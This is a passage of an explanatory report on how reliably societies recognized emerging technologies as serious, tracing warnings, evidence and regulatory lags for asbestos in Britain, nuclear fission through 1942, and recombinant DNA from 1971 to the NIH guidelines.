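# How reliably societies have recognized the moment an emerging technology became serious

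## What it means to recognize a technology as serious in time

New technologies usually come into wide use before anyone knows all their effects. A technology can be serious because it turns out to be dangerous, as asbestos did, because it gives great power to whoever holds it, or, in a few cases like nuclear fission, for both reasons. Societies recognize this in time if they notice before the harm becomes large or irreversible. The main question is how often they have done so. Narrower questions include who noticed first, what evidence changed minds, and how long action took after that.

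A society's recognition that a technology is serious rarely has a single date. The person who first suspects a danger, the specialists who come to accept it and the officials who can order a change are usually different people, and they can recognize the danger decades apart.

This section distinguishes five dates. The *first warning* is the earliest dated statement by an informed person that the technology could cause the harm, or have the power, in question. *Decisive evidence* is the result or event after which most relevant experts accepted the warning, or would have accepted it if they had known of the evidence (some results stay secret for years). *Expert recognition* is the point at which most specialists treat the matter as serious. *Official recognition* is the point at which a body with power to act says the matter is serious. *Binding action* is the first rule, treaty, budget or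 replacement programme that changes what people must do.

The time between two of these dates is a *lag*, and three lags matter most. The first, from decisive evidence to official recognition, is how long knowledge takes to reach government. The second, from official recognition to binding action, is how long government takes to act once it has admitted the problem. The third, from first warning to binding action, covers the whole period. A lag conveys very little without both of its dates, as the history of asbestos shows.

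### Asbestos in Britain, 1898 to 1999

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that manufacturers can spin into cloth. Its dust causes lung scarring, called asbestosis. It also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year.

The British record on asbestos starts with a factory inspector, Lucy Deane. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in a 2001 study of early warnings, recounts how she wrote in 1898 that the dust had proved harmful wherever it hung in the air of a workroom. Under the microscope its particles were sharp, jagged and glass-like. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people who had been working in his room when he started. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that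 factories now took more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked the man's account of his colleagues' deaths.

In 1924 the pathologist William Cooke published the case of Nellie Kershaw, a Rochdale asbestos worker whose lungs were full of scar tissue. Other papers followed, and in 1928 the Factory Department, the government's inspectorate, sent its medical inspector Edward Merewether to examine 363 workers. The department's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, which Merewether wrote with the engineer Charles Price, came out in 1930. Merewether found asbestosis in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more and in none of those with less than four years. The 66% was probably too low, since he saw only people still fit enough to be at work. The first dust regulations are dated 31 December 1931.

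The cancers have a separate history, with its own five dates.

| | Asbestosis | Cancers |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1898, Deane's report | 1935, medical papers linking asbestos with lung cancer |
| Decisive evidence | 1930, Merewether and Price | 1955 for lung cancer; 1960 to 1964 for mesothelioma |
| Expert recognition | 1930 | 1964 for mesothelioma |
| Official recognition | 1930 | Hard to date |
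| Binding action | December 1931 | 1985 ban on blue and brown asbestos; 1999 ban on white |

Binding action on asbestosis came in 1931, 33 years after the first warning in 1898. Nearly all of that time passed before the decisive evidence existed, when hardly anyone was looking for the harm. Within months of Merewether's report, officials were telling manufacturers that the situation was "disquieting", and the rules followed in just under eighteen months. For the cancers, the delay came after specialists knew of the danger. Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but the trade continued. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos 21 years later, and Kazan-Allen's *Asbestos Finally Banned in the United Kingdom* records that white asbestos stayed legal until November 1999, 35 years after experts had accepted the link.

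The table's "hard to date" reflects a real difficulty that will come up with other technologies. In 1949 the Chief Inspector of Factories published a high rate of lung cancer among asbestosis autopsies, which looks like official recognition, but the dust limit Britain adopted under its 1969 regulations took no account of cancer. "Binding" also needs qualifying, because Gee and Greenberg count only two prosecutions under the 1931 rules between 1931 and 1968.

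### Which warning came first

The lag before the 1931 regulations is 33 years only if it is measured from Deane. It is 25 years if measured from Murray's evidence in 1906, and seven if measured from Cooke's paper in 1924. Seven years is fairly short for a new industrial disease.

Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, argues for a late starting date because the early remarks about asbestos were asides. On this view, only someone who knows what happened later would read them as a warning that officials ignored. The inspectors' discussion of asbestos in 1899 filled fewer than six lines of a 536-page volume, and a standard work on dangerous trades from 1902 mentioned the mineral once in 891 pages. The Factory Department did look into asbestos in 1917 but found no new evidence against it. In 1929 a chest specialist still complained that the textbooks left it out.

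This is a strong defence against the charge that officials knew of the harm and did nothing, but a weaker one against the charge that they failed to look for it. Deane had written that only reliable mortality statistics could prove the injury, and that the inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Deane's sentence meets the definition of a first warning, since an informed person named the material and the harm, but its date alone does not show whether a sensible official reading it in 1899 should have acted on it.

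Bartrip's complaint is about hindsight, which psychologists have tried to measure. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes the original experiments. Fischhoff randomly split students in Israel into five groups and had them read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group learned nothing about how the war ended. For each of the other four, he added a last sentence giving a different outcome as the true one: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. All the students then estimated, from the passage, how probable each of the four outcomes had been.

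Students who did not know the ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment, which covered four events. In all 24, believing that an outcome had happened raised the probability students gave it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he told students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the gap was still 9.2 points.

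A smaller result may matter more for the history of warnings. Fischhoff also asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. In one version, students who were given no ending scored it 4.28, while students who believed the British had won scored it 5.78. Knowing the outcome changed which facts looked important. Deane's few lines on asbestos likewise look more important to anyone who has heard of mesothelioma.

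FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the experiment, of which one, with 890 participants, succeeded and two failed. The experiment's exact percentages therefore don't deserve much weight. They still suggest a precaution that takes little effort, which is to look for warnings that proved wrong when counting those from the same years that came true.

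### Why the early moment is hard to use

Even officials with perfect judgement would face another problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, people have built factories, jobs and habits around the technology.

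Asbestos fits this pattern rather well. Bartrip notes that the British industry employed 3,762 people at the 1921 census, so strict rules would have disturbed few livelihoods. The profits of Turner Brothers, the Rochdale firm, peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, a year after most experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma. Even the 1999 ban let asbestos products already in buildings stay there until they wore out. Because mesothelioma appears some 40 years after exposure on average, much of the harm was unavoidable long before the law changed. UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026), a trade body's summary of official figures, gives 2,146 mesothelioma deaths in Britain in 2024. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

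Collingridge thought societies could still exert some control by keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions they could easily reverse if they turned out wrong. *Social Control of Technological Risks* goes further, arguing from forty years of regulation that the dilemma is real but much less crippling than its bare statement suggests. A new technology often does harm in an old way, through smoke or waste that regulators already understand. Nuclear plants and airliners carry layers of backup that work even when nobody can calculate the risk exactly. Scientific research depends on public money, so funders can halt it. The hard cases are technologies that do harm in a new way, as when chemists found that chlorine from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone. Asbestos was a mixed case. Doctors already knew that some dusts ruin lungs, but a cancer that could appear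 40 years after a few months' exposure was new.

### Two ways of being wrong

Waiting for proof risks a *miss*, a real danger that nobody acted on in time, while acting early risks a *false alarm*, a warning that proves wrong. Statisticians call these errors false negatives and false positives, respectively.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| People acted in time | Recognition in time | False alarm, with the cost of needless action |
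| People did not act in time | Miss | False alarm that people ignored, or no warning at all |

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) uses "false positive" more narrowly, for government regulation that later turned out to be unnecessary. Most of its histories are misses, but its editors and advisers chose them largely for that reason, so counting them cannot show what share of warnings prove right. A more serious problem is that the two cells in the table's top row can look identical afterwards, because successful precaution prevents the harm that would have shown the warning to be correct.

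Writers on technological risk also use several terms loosely for events that might prompt action. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of cases by AI Impacts, a research group that studies artificial intelligence, distinguishes between them. A *warning sign* is any event that raises concern about a particular danger, whether or not it does harm. A *warning shot*, in the strict sense, is a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by making people worry about the next one. Because the strict sense excludes nearly everything in the history of technology, a looser sense is more useful here, in which a warning shot is an event, often harmful but short of the worst case, that makes a larger future danger vivid. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was a warning shot only in this looser sense, since AI Impacts rates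 its harm as too small to measure.

A *fire alarm*, by contrast, makes it common knowledge that acting is now socially acceptable, meaning that each person knows it and knows that the others know it too. It need not add any information about the danger. Whether people really wait for such a signal is disputed. The nearest thing to a fire alarm for asbestos was probably a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had contracted mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months in an asbestos plant. Specialists had accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma for 18 years, and the epidemiologist Richard Doll, whose study had established the lung cancer risk, called the programme unscientific and emotional. The government responded with a licensing scheme and tighter dust limits by 1984.

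The five main cases are nuclear fission, recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms), ozone depletion, cryptography and social media. This report uses them because the gap between knowing and acting appeared at a different point in each. They are not a random sample, and their fame makes them unusual, so they are better evidence of how societies recognize that a technology is serious than of how often they do so in time.

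## Recognition by experts without commitment by governments: nuclear fission, 1933 to 1942

A few experts can be right about a technology for years before any institution commits money or makes rules. Nuclear fission is the usual example. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but the United States government did not fully commit to building an atomic bomb until September 1942. Whether the government was slow to act depends on what Szilard and his colleagues knew at each point, and for much of those nine years they knew less than the usual account implies.

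### An idea without a mechanism, 1933 to 1938

Scientists had known since the early 1900s that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces three decades of argument over whether anyone would ever release it. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine". The agency that cabled his remark abroad left out the qualifications, so *Marsh of Science* (1933), in New Zealand's Evening Star, reported only that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

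Rutherford's claim was right as he had qualified it. Two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms in 1932 by firing protons at them, and each split released far more energy than the proton had carried. But only about one proton in a hundred million split an atom, so running the machine took much more energy than the splits released. Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, was among those who told reporters they agreed with Rutherford. Privately, Rutherford kept a more open mind. Around 1930 he had told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence.

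Szilard, who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in London and soon thought of a way round the problem. (Some accounts date the idea to 12 September, while the BBC's *A Point of View* puts it in early October.) Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If a nucleus of some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a single reaction could lead to two more, then four, then eight. After eighty doublings there would be about a million billion billion reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

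Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he warned officials of a small but real possibility of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", a dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later. This was a first warning by the definition used for asbestos, but leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm for it.

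Officials in 1935 had good reason not to spend money on Szilard's patent. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein goes through it line by line and finds that it describes neither a bomb nor much of a reactor. Szilard named no element that would work. His main example had carbon and beryllium passing neutrons back and forth, some of them in bound pairs that nobody had observed. A reader of the blog pointed out that Rutherford had proposed such pairs in 1920, so the idea was not eccentric for its time, but that was still no reason to fund it. On 21 December 1938 Szilard himself wrote to the Admiralty, which held the patent, to withdraw it because he could not make the process work.

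He was giving up in the same month that two chemists in Berlin found what he had been missing. The discovery had been possible since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium and thought they were making new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the uranium nucleus might instead be breaking into large pieces. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that she offered no proof and that her paper had little influence. Physicists expected a neutron to knock only a particle or two off a nucleus.

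In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that uranium struck by neutrons yields barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, worked out the explanation with her nephew Otto Frisch. The extra neutron makes the nucleus stretch like a drop of liquid until it splits, releasing about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few for a chemical reaction. Meitner and Frisch called this fission. Szilard heard of it in January 1939 and cabled the Admiralty to keep his patent after all.

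### Why the number of neutrons was decisive

Fission released plenty of energy, but in January 1939 nobody had shown that it also released the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. One neutron starts each fission, so the reaction grows if, on average, more than one of the neutrons released splits another nucleus, and dies away if fewer than one does. Some neutrons always escape from the uranium or are absorbed by atoms that do not split, so each fission has to release comfortably more than one.

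Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia as a refugee from Italy, thought fission unlikely to release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard wanted the subject kept secret in case it did, and asked Rabi to tell Fermi so. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalls that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying.

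This conversation took place in early 1939, after the discovery of fission, and not in 1933, when Rabi had sided with Rutherford. The only account of it is Szilard's, which he taped from memory long afterwards and his editors published four years after his death. He may have made the 10 per cent figure neater in retelling the story, especially since events had proved him right. The disagreement is better documented, since Fermi's letters from that February show no interest in secrecy. Szilard said that both men wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

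A small experiment settled the question. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and worked with Walter Zinn, another physicist in New York. Radiation from the radium drove slow neutrons out of beryllium and into uranium, so any fast neutrons that appeared had to come from fission. They saw fast neutrons on 3 March 1939, after a single afternoon's work. Fermi's group found them too, and the Columbia physicists estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction barely possible. In Paris, a team under Frédéric Joliot estimated between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, but the French overestimate was the result that convinced most physicists.

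### The attempt to withhold publication

Szilard had written to Joliot on 2 February, before anyone had a result, that physicists in New York might want to stop publication and that he would cable if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot to ask for help for a fellow refugee, but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and on 18 March the French reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, though not yet how many.

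By then German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi had agreed to hold back the Columbia papers, against his own judgement, because Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller had outvoted him. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr promised support, although Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. Unlike the moratorium that biologists agreed on in 1974, the plan was to hide results without stopping the research.

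Joliot refused in the first week of April. Weart reconstructs his reasons from letters and interviews. Joliot believed in open science. He also thought that a bomb, if possible at all, would take tons of uranium and many years. He expected power stations sooner, and his team needed to publish first to get money for them. An American press release had wrongly announced that a group in Washington already had the French result. And as far as Joliot could tell, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart suggests that he might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr.

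The French published their neutron count on 22 April. Within days German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a project. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. Weart calls the outcome disastrous, which it was for Szilard's plan. But the open paper also got governments to look at the subject, which Szilard's private warnings had failed to do since 1935.

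### A committee in place of a programme

The American government first heard about fission in March 1939, when Fermi briefed the Navy, which asked to be kept informed. Szilard asked the Navy for money in July and got none. He then went to Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, delivered it on 11 October, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. On 1 November the committee reported that an atomic bomb was possible.

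This official recognition came seven or eight months after the neutron experiments, and almost nothing followed from it. Szilard recalled that at the committee's first meeting an Army colonel said it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. The Army and Navy provided $6,000, mainly for graphite, but not until February 1940. In June, Briggs called together an advisory group of physicists and told them at the start that the group would dissolve when the meeting ended. He explained that if the work failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent money on the advice of recent immigrants.

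*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history issued in August 1945, records that Columbia received a $40,000 contract in November 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, at a time when one radar laboratory in Massachusetts had a budget of several million dollars. Ord puts American spending at about $15 million for the three years to late 1942 and $1.8 billion for the next three, more than a hundred times as much. Since so little had been approved by November 1941, most of the $15 million must have been spent in the final year of the first period, so the early commitment was even smaller than Ord's figure suggests.

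### From tons to pounds

Briggs had some excuse, because in 1939 nobody had described a bomb that an aircraft could carry. That May, Joliot's colleague Francis Perrin had published an estimate that an explosion would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 with a neutron-reflecting casing. Bohr said that building a bomb would require turning the United States into one huge factory.

In February 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, recalculated how much uranium a bomb would need. They assumed fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235, the form that splits easily, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. In a reaction that relies on slow neutrons, the heat pushes the uranium apart before much of it has split, and the bomb fizzles. They estimated that a bomb would need "something like a pound or two" of uranium-235, and sent the result to the British government in a secret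 memorandum instead of publishing it.

This was the decisive evidence for a usable bomb, as opposed to a chain reaction, and hardly any physicist outside Britain knew of it. Ord reports that the Americans had not thought of using fast neutrons until the British told them, two years into the American programme. The memorandum led Britain to set up a scientific group, the MAUD committee, which reported in July 1941 that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons, so the estimate was good enough to plan with. But the committee also estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times that. A correct cost estimate might well have deterred governments.

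According to the Smyth Report, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American war research, saw a draft of this report in the summer of 1941, and Conant received the official copy on 3 October. The usual story that it lay unread in Washington is therefore not quite right. But Briggs did file it away without showing it to his scientists, so the physicists who most needed it did not read it. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over that summer to find out why nobody had replied, discovered what had happened and took the British results straight to Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist in California.

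Oliphant's visit still mattered. Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the Americans had by then concluded that a reactor was probably feasible but a bomb was too hard to be worth the effort, and that the British changed the Americans' minds. Bush took the matter to Roosevelt that autumn. In December 1941 the government decided to enlarge the programme, and in September 1942 it gave the project top priority and put an Army officer, Leslie Groves, in charge.

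| | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Szilard's approaches to British officials and physicists | 1935 |
| Decisive evidence for a chain reaction | Neutron counts in New York and Paris | March and April 1939 |
| Official recognition | Uranium Committee's report to Roosevelt | November 1939 |
| Decisive evidence for a bomb | Frisch and Peierls's memorandum, secret | February 1940 |
| Expert recognition | MAUD report in Britain; National Academy of Sciences report in the US | July and November 1941 |
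| Binding action | Groves's appointment and top priority | September 1942 |

The US government had a committee on the subject before most physicists believed a bomb was practical, and before anyone had good grounds to believe it. Binding action came seven years after the first warning in 1935, but for most of that time Szilard knew of no mechanism to support his worry. It came two years and seven months after the memorandum of February 1940, and fourteen months after the MAUD report of July 1941. That last lag is slightly shorter than the one between Merewether's asbestos report and the British dust rules. The serious failure was narrower than nine years of neglect. A secret result took more than a year to cross the Atlantic, and the man who received it did not pass it on.

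### Five countries with the same physics

One country's history cannot show whether a different committee would have done better. Ord partly overcomes this limitation by treating the war as a natural experiment, since five great powers began work on fission at about the same time.

| Country | Commitment | Result by August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Secret war office project from April 1939, moderate support | No self-sustaining reactor |
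| Britain | Moderate support from 1940 | Shared its results with the US and sent scientists there |
| Japan | Moderate support from 1941, about 100 researchers | No bomb |
| Soviet Union | Official programme from 1939, cut back in 1941, about 50 staff in 1943 | No bomb until 1949 |
| United States | Minor until 1942, then 125,000 workers at the peak in 1944 | Two types of bomb |

Physicists in all five countries saw what fission might do, so seeing it early does not explain who succeeded. Germany moved first and was slightly ahead for a while. By April 1942 its scientists had a test reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Werner Heisenberg realized after the war that this result would have justified asking for a vastly larger programme, but the German physicists had not asked. Money alone was probably not the obstacle, since Germany spent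 more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb.

The comparison of the five cases has obvious flaws. Conditions differed between the countries, since Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and Hitler had driven out many of Germany's best physicists. The cases also weren't independent, because the British told the Americans what they knew and Soviet spies took a good deal from both. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that governments commit once enough experts are convinced.

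Ord concludes that individuals mattered a great deal, and names Oliphant, Groves and Briggs among those who may have made the bomb arrive a year or more earlier or later. He admits that such a list favours people whose actions turned out to be important. Wellerstein gives more weight to institutions, and he calls Bush probably the most important single person in getting the bomb project started, whereas Ord lists Bush among those who delayed it. These descriptions can both be true if Bush held the project back in 1940 and got it started in late 1941, in which case the British evidence changed his course.

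### What Szilard's efforts changed

In a 72-page study, Katja Grace examined whether Szilard foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, published the study in 2015, and MIRI's *New report* summarizes her findings. Szilard's predictions hold up well. He said that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the war with Germany.

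The results of Szilard's actions were more mixed. Grace finds it unclear whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but it did neither. The letter to Roosevelt led to a committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have arrived at a much different time if Szilard and Einstein had never written it.

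Grace rates the secrecy campaign higher and thinks it probably slowed the German project somewhat. The campaign continued after Joliot's refusal. In the spring of 1940 Szilard asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram, the head of his department, took Szilard's side. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Scientists ran this arrangement themselves, and it was voluntary throughout.

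Of the results kept secret, the carbon measurement is the most likely to have mattered. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and came to depend on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged. Weart thinks publishing the correct value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Soviet physicists published an accurate value in an American journal in 1940, and Ord notes that the Germans apparently never noticed it. Szilard also stopped a paper by Louis Turner that suggested a route to plutonium, the other material for a bomb, but German physicists worked out the same idea within about two months. Grace adds that the German programme fell so far behind for unrelated reasons that slowing it may have made little difference.

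### When action means building the weapon

Binding action on fission meant building a bomb, whereas on asbestos it had meant reducing dust. Frisch and Peierls wrote that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Frisch said later that the idea was obvious enough for German scientists to be working on it already.

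The physicists warned, correctly, that fission could make an enormously powerful weapon. They also warned that Germany might get it first, which proved wrong, although Ord thinks the fear was reasonable at the time and not a fantasy even in hindsight. Governments committed money mostly because of the German threat. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

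So an earlier commitment would not obviously have made anyone safer. It might have ended the war sooner, or put the bomb into use sooner. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people within five months. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in London, also passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, so the Soviet government had it about as early as most American physicists did. Ord judges that the Allied programme sped up the Soviet bomb considerably.

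Attempts to limit the danger came later and got much less support. In 1944 Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill rejected the idea. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender on clearly stated terms, but the petition never reached him.

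## Precaution before any harm was shown: recombinant DNA, 1971 to the 1980s

*Precaution* means acting on a plausible mechanism of harm before anyone has evidence that the harm occurs. Britain's asbestos rules of 1931 were not precautionary in this sense, because Merewether had already found the disease in the workers he examined. Molecular biologists took precautions in the 1970s when they stopped some of their own experiments because of a danger nobody had observed. The danger turned out to be very small or absent. Whether they made a mistake depends on what they could have known at the time and on what was lost by the delay.

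### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA at a particular sequence and leave "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA the same enzyme has cut. These ends let a biologist splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their main chromosome. Once the plasmid is inside a bacterium, the bacterium copies the gene as it divides and may also make the protein the gene codes for, such as insulin.

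In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. One of Berg's graduate students, Janet Mertz, described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about it. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Pollack telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. (Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main American funder of biomedical research, for much of the controversy.)

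Pollack worried about the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which biologists use for most of this work and which also lives in the human gut. If the hybrid DNA got into *E. coli*, the bacteria might colonize a laboratory worker, carry tumour genes into the intestine and spread to other people. Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Each of these steps was conceivable, but nobody had seen any of them happen.

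Accounts differ on whether Berg planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Fredrickson writes that Berg had planned this step and postponed it, whereas the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that he never intended to do it deliberately. Either way, Berg was annoyed at first, but he asked other scientists what they thought and put the work on hold that autumn because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe. He had some reason for doubt, because many people entering the field were biochemists who treated viruses as chemical reagents and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

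Berg then organized a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The experts found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in people. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and the available records on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. One participant, Francis Black of Yale, said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for progress against cancer. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people who had nothing to do with the experiments.

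### From one halted experiment to a moratorium

Only one laboratory had stopped any work by June 1973, when Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen had used a cutting enzyme to join two plasmids. With this method, almost any competent laboratory could combine almost any DNA. On the last morning, the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences asking it to study the hazards, and to publish the letter. The journal *Science* printed it in September.

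The Academy turned to Berg, who met a handful of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Their own letter, published that July, asked scientists everywhere to join a *moratorium*, an agreed temporary halt, on two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. Unlike the physicists of 1939, the biologists published their fears and stopped the experiments. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied, although nobody had the power to make them.

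About 150 people attended the international meeting at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, argued for *biological containment*, the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to scientists if somebody fell ill and sued. The organizers stayed up that night writing a statement, and a large majority accepted it the next day. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson, who had signed the moratorium letter seven months earlier.

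The statement ended the moratorium and matched safety measures to the guessed hazard of each type of experiment. It also named some experiments that nobody should do yet. NIH's new committee immediately recommended these proposals as interim rules, and the full guidelines followed in 1976. Sources date them to either June or July because NIH issued them in June and the Federal Register printed them on 7 July (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

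| | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Pollack's call to Berg | June 1971 |
| Decisive evidence | None of harm; Boyer's talk showed that the technique was easy | June 1973 |
| Expert recognition | Moratorium letter | July 1974 |
| Official recognition | NIH sets up its advisory committee | October 1974 |
| Binding action | NIH guidelines | Mid-1976 |

Binding action came five years after the first warning in 1971 and three years after Boyer's talk in 1973. For asbestosis, it came 33 years after Deane's report. The gap is more striking because the biologists never had an equivalent of Merewether's 1930 study. At first, though, the guidelines were binding only on research that NIH paid for. Other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

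### How the containment levels worked

The guidelines assigned each permitted experiment a physical containment level for the laboratory and a biological containment level for the organism. The biological levels were named after K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had been kept in laboratories since the 1920s and colonizes the human bowel poorly.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
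| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air leaks in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 strain |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
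| EK3 | An EK2 strain that had also passed feeding tests in animals |

The survival standard is less strict than it sounds. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so spilling it could still leave some 10,000 survivors. Biological containment therefore worked best together with physical barriers, which made a large spill less likely. According to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), the weakened strains also turned out to be hardier than their designers believed.

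### The evidence that lowered concern

Most of the reassurance came from specialists in infectious disease, a subject in which many molecular biologists had little training. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 becoming an epidemic germ. The strain could not establish itself in a normal intestine, and a stray piece of foreign DNA is not enough to cause disease. Fredrickson notes that one of the Asilomar working groups had made similar calculations two years earlier, but the debate moved too fast for people to think about them properly.

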